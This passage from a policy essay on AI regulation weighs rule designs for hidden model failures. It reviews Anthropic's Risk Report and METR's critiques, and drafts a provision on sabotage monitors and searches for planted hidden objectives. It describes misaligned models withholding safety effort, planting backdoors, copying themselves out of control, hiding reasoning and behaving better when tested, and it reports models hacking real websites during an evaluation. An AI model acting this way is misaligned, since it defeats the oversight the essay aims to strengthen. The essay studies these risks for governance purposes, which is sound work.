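| Higher penalty for not acting | 8 | 12 | −10 | −8 | −14 | −12 | No plan |
| Both penalties higher | 15 | 12 | −10 | −15 | −14 | −12 | Plan and act |

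In the first row, the firm learns through planning how to save money. For example, a food processor might discover that a cleaner production line also wastes less meat. Such a firm needs little pressure to act once it has done the analysis.

The second row shows the paperwork problem, in which a developer documents a process but doesn't follow it. An AI developer's plan might require it to delay a release and investigate further if a probe raises an alarm. If the delay would cost $10 million and the expected penalty for ignoring the alarm is only $3 million, the developer's most profitable choice is to write the plan, pay for the analysis and release the model anyway.

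Raising only the penalty for not acting can backfire, as the third row shows. The developer would follow any plan it wrote, but it does better by not writing one and paying the $8 million penalty. With these costs, a developer plans and acts only if *Q* exceeds 10 and *P* exceeds 12. A developer could also avoid this penalty by writing a plan that commits it to very little, so a regulator needs the power to reject weak plans.

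The penalties in the table are expected penalties, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. An inspector will almost always notice a missing plan, but ignored alarms can be harder to detect. An expected penalty of $12 million requires a fine of $120 million if the inspector notices one in ten ignored alarms, but only $30 million if the inspector notices four in ten. Access to internal records can therefore do as much to enforce the rule as a larger fine, because it can help inspectors notice more ignored alarms.

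Even a developer that acts on everything it finds has a reason to search badly. Suppose each fault costs $10 million to deal with, and a thorough search has a 30% chance of finding one, compared with 5% for a weak search. The expected cost of dealing with a fault is $3 million after a thorough search and $0.5 million after a weak one. The weak search therefore saves the developer $2.5 million, plus the difference in the cost of the search itself, and the developer never faces the penalty for ignoring a finding. Fear of a scandal or lawsuit gives it a reason to search well, but a weaker one if nobody is likely to trace later harm to the fault. To correct this incentive, an outside reviewer has to judge the quality of the search.

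### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of what such a reviewer would receive. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one more capable than any it had released. Its section on misalignment follows most of the steps of a management-based rule, although no law required it to take this form.

Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include withholding effort on safety research, planting backdoors in code to help later models, and copying itself out of the company's control. It then argued for eight claims, four of which matter most here:

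- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without being noticed.
- The misalignment Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
- Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations may exist, but its expected harm is low.

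Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. It also recorded that it might have underestimated models' covert abilities, how often they recognise tests, how hard it could be to find misalignment limited to particular situations, and how much harm that misalignment could do.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models' covert capabilities are weak. If the models could hide their actions well, the absence of evidence for misalignment would mean much less. Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail without this one. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence for it came from evaluations in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions.

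Interpretability figures more in Anthropic's definition of the problem than in its headline claims. The company defines a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. The definition mentions "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist" as a way to gain that understanding. None of the eight claims, as worded, describes a mechanism that researchers found or ruled out inside a model. The evidence on covert capabilities came mainly from what models wrote and did.

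That evidence may not hold for later models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer that relied on a model's inability to do this would need new evidence for each new model, and methods that read internal activity are an obvious way to get it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a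 higher level of risk.

If a rule required only that the reviewer agree with the developer's conclusion, this review would count as a pass. The reviewers' doubts about the method would go unrecorded, even though those doubts matter more for the next model. A reviewer under a management-based rule should therefore give a separate verdict on each step: whether the list of failures is complete, whether the analyses could have detected them, whether the developer acted on the findings, and whether the conclusion follows.

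Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz came to a similar doubt because of a public incident. During one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

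The evidence METR saw varied between reviews. The October review was fairly light and used only the internal report. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In that earlier review, METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

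More access can change a reviewer's findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

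Outside review has also led to corrections. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion in that area, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Revising a report shows that a company responded to the review, but not that it changed how it runs its models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do the job of a regulator because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it shares a building with some of them, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The published reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but not whether a more independent reviewer would have been harsher. The objection that METR lacks authority is hard to answer,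 because Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

A statute could remove that veto and let the regulator choose the reviewer. It could still let a developer redact trade secrets if the reviewer may say publicly when a redaction hides evidence that the review's conclusions depend on, as METR was allowed to do in its November assessment. The statute should also require a new review whenever a model becomes substantially more capable. METR agreed in October that the risk was low mainly because July's models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and that could change with the next release.

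## Rules that combine the three kinds

A legislature can combine rules, since a documented process is a weak safeguard against failures that can be tested for directly and tests don't help with failures that nobody can score. It can set an outcome and list methods it will accept as sufficient, apply different rules to different failures, or start with loose duties and tighten them as knowledge improves.

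### Outcome duties with accepted methods

An accepted method is a technique that the law presumes is enough to meet an outcome duty but does not require. Building codes often work this way. The code requires a wall to keep water out, and an official document describes walls that are presumed to comply. A builder who follows the document needs no further proof, but one who uses another design has to persuade an official that it complies, as the builders of New Zealand's leaky houses did. Harmonised standards have the same effect in EU law.

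This arrangement gives cautious firms certainty and leaves inventive ones free to try something else. The regulator can also change the list without asking the legislature to amend the statute.

In practice, however, the optional method can become compulsory. Suppose an accepted method costs a developer $1 million to apply, and a newer one costs $600,000. To use the newer method, the developer must spend another $300,000 to prove it is good enough. There is also a 20% chance that the regulator rejects it, which would delay the release at a cost of $5 million. The expected cost is then $1.9 million, so the developer chooses the older method. It would probably do so even if the newer one found more failures. If an early ruling from the regulator cut the risk of rejection to 1%, the expected cost of the newer method would fall to $950,000, less than that of the older one.

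For example, aviation authorities accept a standard called DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software is fit to fly, and manufacturers almost always use it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the standard suits neural networks badly because it requires engineers to trace the software's behaviour back to written requirements, while a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data. A firm that wants to use a neural network in an aircraft therefore can't rely on the usual standard.

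The arrangement works best when someone can measure the outcome. The regulator can then test the accepted method, remove it from the list if it fails, and apply the same test to new methods. Without a measure, inspectors can check only whether the developer used the listed method, so the outcome duty will operate as a prescriptive rule.

Article 13 of the AI Act could develop in this way. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) suggests that sector-specific standards could set out where providers need an interpretable model and where an explanation added afterwards is enough. Schnurr also thinks that providers can generally meet the duty to make a system's output interpretable by giving information about its characteristics, capabilities and limits. It would be easy to check whether they had done so, but a bank could know a system's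 error rate and still not know why the system rejected an applicant. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, although the think tank that published the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

### Explainability in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 that follows this model in form. Its title, as given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), includes both "detailed specifications" and "associated acceptable means of compliance". 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone operators, describes those means as non-binding and places explainability under the specification on human-centred design.

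The outcome is vague. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", which is little more precise than Article 13's "sufficiently transparent". According to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would require organisations to define their own measurable performance indicators.

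EASA based the proposal on its earlier guidance, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) applies that guidance to AI agents that direct simulated air traffic. The guidance makes the validity of explanations an objective and lists anticipated means of compliance for related duties, such as keeping easily retrievable logs with enough information to identify deviations. An inspector can check the logs quickly. To assess whether the explanations are valid, the framework relies on people who judge how well the agents plan.

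EASA therefore treats explainability as an outcome with accepted methods but no common pass mark. It is also mainly concerned with whether pilots and controllers can understand an output and intervene, rather than with finding hidden failures inside a model. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. If EASA adopted that view, the outcome requirement would become a restriction on the type of model.

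### Sorting failures by measurability

Schnurr's proposal for accuracy under the AI Act shows how a law could use different rules for measurable and unmeasurable outcomes. Where accepted metrics exist, a system would have to match the average human, or a better non-AI system if one is in common use. If other AI systems already do the task well, they would count in the comparison too. A system that met this benchmark could benefit from a presumption of conformity. If a system fell short, its provider could still try to prove that its benefits outweighed the risks. Where nobody can measure accuracy, authorities would decide case by case whether the system was accurate enough to avoid putting its users at risk.

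A detection standard suits a hidden failure if testers can plant the failure in a model and prove it is there, if the test also includes models without the failure, and if detectors developed on planted failures also catch natural ones. Other hidden failures need a documented process.

Sabotage by AI agents is a good candidate for a detection standard because researchers can stage it and real incidents may leave a record of actions for comparison. For hidden objectives, rules should require a documented process for now, because tests with planted objectives do not yet support a pass mark. The third condition is still largely unmet for every type of failure, so regulators should initially use detection standards only to reject poor methods.

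Sorting failures has a drawback, because developers will spend their money on the duties that are enforced most strictly. If a failed detection test blocks a release while a poor search brings only a critical letter, developers will move staff from the search to the test. The law should therefore make each duty a separate condition of release, so that a high detection score cannot make up for a careless search. The regulator should also decide which failures go on which list, because a developer that would rather write a plan than take a test has an incentive to argue that a failure cannot be measured.

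Some risks may be too serious for either kind of rule. According to 120magl, the aviation proposal initially excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA told Halldale that it would not permit systems to keep learning during operation. A legislature could similarly bar a frontier model from running a power grid without human control until someone can test it for hidden objectives.

### Moving from principles to specific rules

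A legislature could also start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and add specific rules as best practices emerge, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al.) recommends. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and agencies would urgently build their own expertise. The same advice applies to technical standards, which can also become too detailed too soon. Some rules could be specific from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report.

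The advice can apply to a process as well as an outcome. They propose four questions for deciding how specific a rule should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do firms' incentives match the public interest?

The answers to the first two questions are good enough to support a numerical test for backdoors in small image classifiers. They are poor for hidden objectives in a frontier model, so a legislature can't do much better there than to require an adequate search.

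Who should write the details depends on who has the expertise, how often the details will change, whose incentives fit the public interest, and whether a higher authority can supervise the work. Statutes are usually the slowest to update, but standards bodies can also be slow, and industry may dominate them. A regulator can limit that danger by keeping the power to decide whether following a standard creates a presumption of compliance.

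Some of the assumptions that Schuett and co-authors list behind their advice hold better for one failure than for another. They assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but outside research teams built the backdoor detectors that competed in TrojAI. They also assume that regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is probably true of hidden objectives, even though there is no agreed standard for an adequate search. They assume too that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is more plausible for a few very large companies than for a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

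American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Regulators first set specific requirements for power plants, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that these could not prevent major accidents, and critics also found them too burdensome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began shifting towards broader principles in the 1990s. Schuett and co-authors point out that this history is an imperfect guide to AI, because the American military developed nuclear technology first and regulators initially knew more than the industry did.

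A plan to tighten the rules later needs a timetable, because developers may prefer a vague duty and an agency with few staff may never replace it. The statute could require the regulator to review each failure every two years, decide whether a test has become good enough to replace the documented process, and publish its reasons. The review should also allow the regulator to suspend a pass mark and return to judging the developer's search if new models learn to recognise the test.

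### How a draft rule changed in seven weeks

Few people have tested how a rule on explanations improves as its writers revise it. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, a 2024 paper by Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, describes one attempt. The researchers paired a sociology undergraduate who had taken courses in health policy with a computer science undergraduate. Each had a doctoral student and a professor as advisers. After a week of background research, the pair spent seven weeks writing and revising a policy on explaining AI decisions.

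Each week, the policy student wrote a draft and the engineering student tried to comply with it, using models that predicted, for example, heart disease or loan defaults. The engineering student also often designed an obviously bad model or explanation that still satisfied the draft. The whole team then discussed what had gone wrong.

The first drafts mostly required disclosure. One required disclosing the use of protected characteristics such as race and age. Another required a tool to be accompanied by a plain-language account of its "step-by-step decision-making process" and an indication of its confidence. The engineers didn't know what kind of explanation would comply. When the next draft asked for a method of "confidence scoring", they couldn't tell whether this meant the model's confidence, the explanation tool's score or something else. The policy student replaced it with "industry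 best practices", but the field had no agreed practices.

A precise limit also failed. To prevent long, unreadable explanations, one draft limited them to three lines of 12-point type. An inspector could have checked this with a ruler, but the engineers could not fit an adequate explanation into the space. The policy student later dropped the limit, and the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

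By the seventh week, the draft stated its purpose and its audiences. Developers had to write a user guide at an eighth-grade reading level, with at least one example of good use and one of misuse. They also had to explain individual outputs, using a method of their choice, and describe how people affected by a decision would learn about the tool's role in it.

At first the participants relied on evidence that was easy to document, such as accuracy figures, the source of the data and charts from explanation tools. In the sixth week they realised that none of this showed whether users understood the explanations. Nahar and colleagues concluded that developers should supply studies with human subjects as well as technical evidence. For instance, a lender could show loan officers a set of explained decisions and count how many of the model's mistakes they notice. The draft from the seventh week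 still did not require proof that the explanations worked.

The team used public datasets and no real users, and it did not settle on one policy to recommend. Its results are most useful as a guide to method. Someone who tries to satisfy a draft rule with as little effort as possible can find a loophole within a week that a legislature might otherwise discover only after years of enforcement.

### Who runs the tests and who must prove the result

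A human-subject study or a test with planted failures is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. The table compares the candidates.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model, the staff and the computing power | Can choose easy failures and leave out bad results |
| Accredited outside tester | Can build up experience across several developers | May attract clients by being lenient |
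| Regulator | Gains nothing commercially from a pass | May lack people who can plant realistic failures |

Nahar and colleagues note that outside auditors can have perverse incentives and start a race to the bottom. This danger is greatest when the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator could instead assign testers and pay them from a fund that all large developers pay into. It could also run some of the tests itself, as NIST did for TrojAI. Schuett and co-authors want regulators eventually to be able to assess developers' evidence without outside help, and suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

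EASA's 2026 paper suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that it does if a safety-related activity relies on them unchecked. The same distinction applies to AI detection methods, because staff can check an alarm but nobody follows up a clean result. A developer should therefore have to prove the method in an independent test before relying on a clean result to release a model.

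The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a law requires a method to detect more than 90% of planted failures, and the method catches 27 of 30. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. If the developer has to prove compliance with 95% confidence, it will fail, and the model will stay off the market. If the regulator instead has to prove a breach with the same confidence, it will fail too, and the developer can release the model.

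The developer should bear the burden of proof for a measurable failure, because it can pay for a larger test if the first is inconclusive. No developer can prove that a model has no hidden objective, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. The developer should instead have to prove that it searched adequately for one. It could do so in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *From Principles to Rules* suggests requiring a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier system.

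### A worked provision

Consider a hypothetical frontier model that carries out long office tasks as an agent. The regulator can test how well a monitor catches sabotage, but has no way to score the search for hidden objectives. A short provision might read as follows:

1. The developer must monitor the model whenever it works as an agent. In a sealed test, the monitor must flag no more than 1% of honest tasks and catch at least as many sabotaged tasks as the regulator's reference monitor. The developer may use any method.
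2. A monitor on the regulator's list of accepted methods satisfies the test in clause 1 for twelve months, but only for the kinds of model on which it has passed.
3. Before release, the developer must search for hidden objectives with the methods most likely to find them, act on the findings, and prove that the search was adequate.
4. The developer's search team must also examine altered copies of the model without knowing which contain planted objectives. A report of no findings counts only for the types of objective that the team found in those copies.
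5. A tester whom the regulator assigns must run the test in clause 1, prepare the copies for clause 4 and review the search.
6. Every two years, the regulator must decide whether a scored test can replace clause 3, and publish its reasons.

An honest developer uses a probe as its monitor. The sealed test contains 300 sabotaged tasks and 2,000 honest ones. The probe catches 261 of the sabotaged tasks and wrongly flags 10 honest ones, or 0.5%. The reference monitor, which reads only text, catches 240, so the probe passes. The developer's search team finds nothing in the release model. In the altered copies, it identifies three of the four planted objectives but misses one that appears only when the model talks to business customers. The developer can release the model if the tester considers the search adequate, but it can't claim to have ruled out objectives of that type. The provision therefore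 allows a model with a hidden objective to be released, although the regulator knows where the search was weak and can require closer monitoring of business use.

A developer that does the minimum will adopt the reference monitor, which satisfies clause 1 without anyone looking inside the model. That is acceptable if the legislature's aim is to stop sabotage. But the draft would also let the developer make the monitor less sensitive after the test and ignore its alarms. The developer has good reason to do both, because at one million honest tasks a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms for people to check. Clause 1 should therefore require the developer to keep the tested settings and to halt each flagged task until someone has reviewed it.

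If the same developer runs a low-effort search for hidden objectives, and its team finds only one of the four planted ones, its report of no findings counts only for that type of objective. The developer will struggle to prove that the search was adequate. Another developer might learn which objectives the tester usually plants and train its staff to find those. Varying the planted objectives makes this harder, but the provision cannot measure how well the team would find an objective that nobody planted.

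Suppose researchers invent a technique that the drafters did not foresee, which traces a model's objectives back to the training documents that produced them. If the technique can also catch sabotage, a developer can enter it in the sealed test immediately. The developer doesn't have to argue that it is equivalent to a probe, but must pay for a full test that users of a listed method can skip. For hidden objectives, the tester has no score to rely on. The developer could run the new technique alongside its old one on the altered copies. If the new technique finds all four planted objectives and the old one finds two, the tester has some reason to prefer the new one, but four copies are too few to be conclusive.

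Clause 3 requires "the methods most likely to find" hidden objectives, so it could then make the new technique compulsory for everyone without a decision by the legislature. Other developers may adopt the technique just to avoid an argument with the tester, even if it works badly on their own models. To prevent this, the regulator could require a new technique to outperform older ones on altered copies from several developers before treating it as the most likely to succeed, and then only for the types of objective tested.
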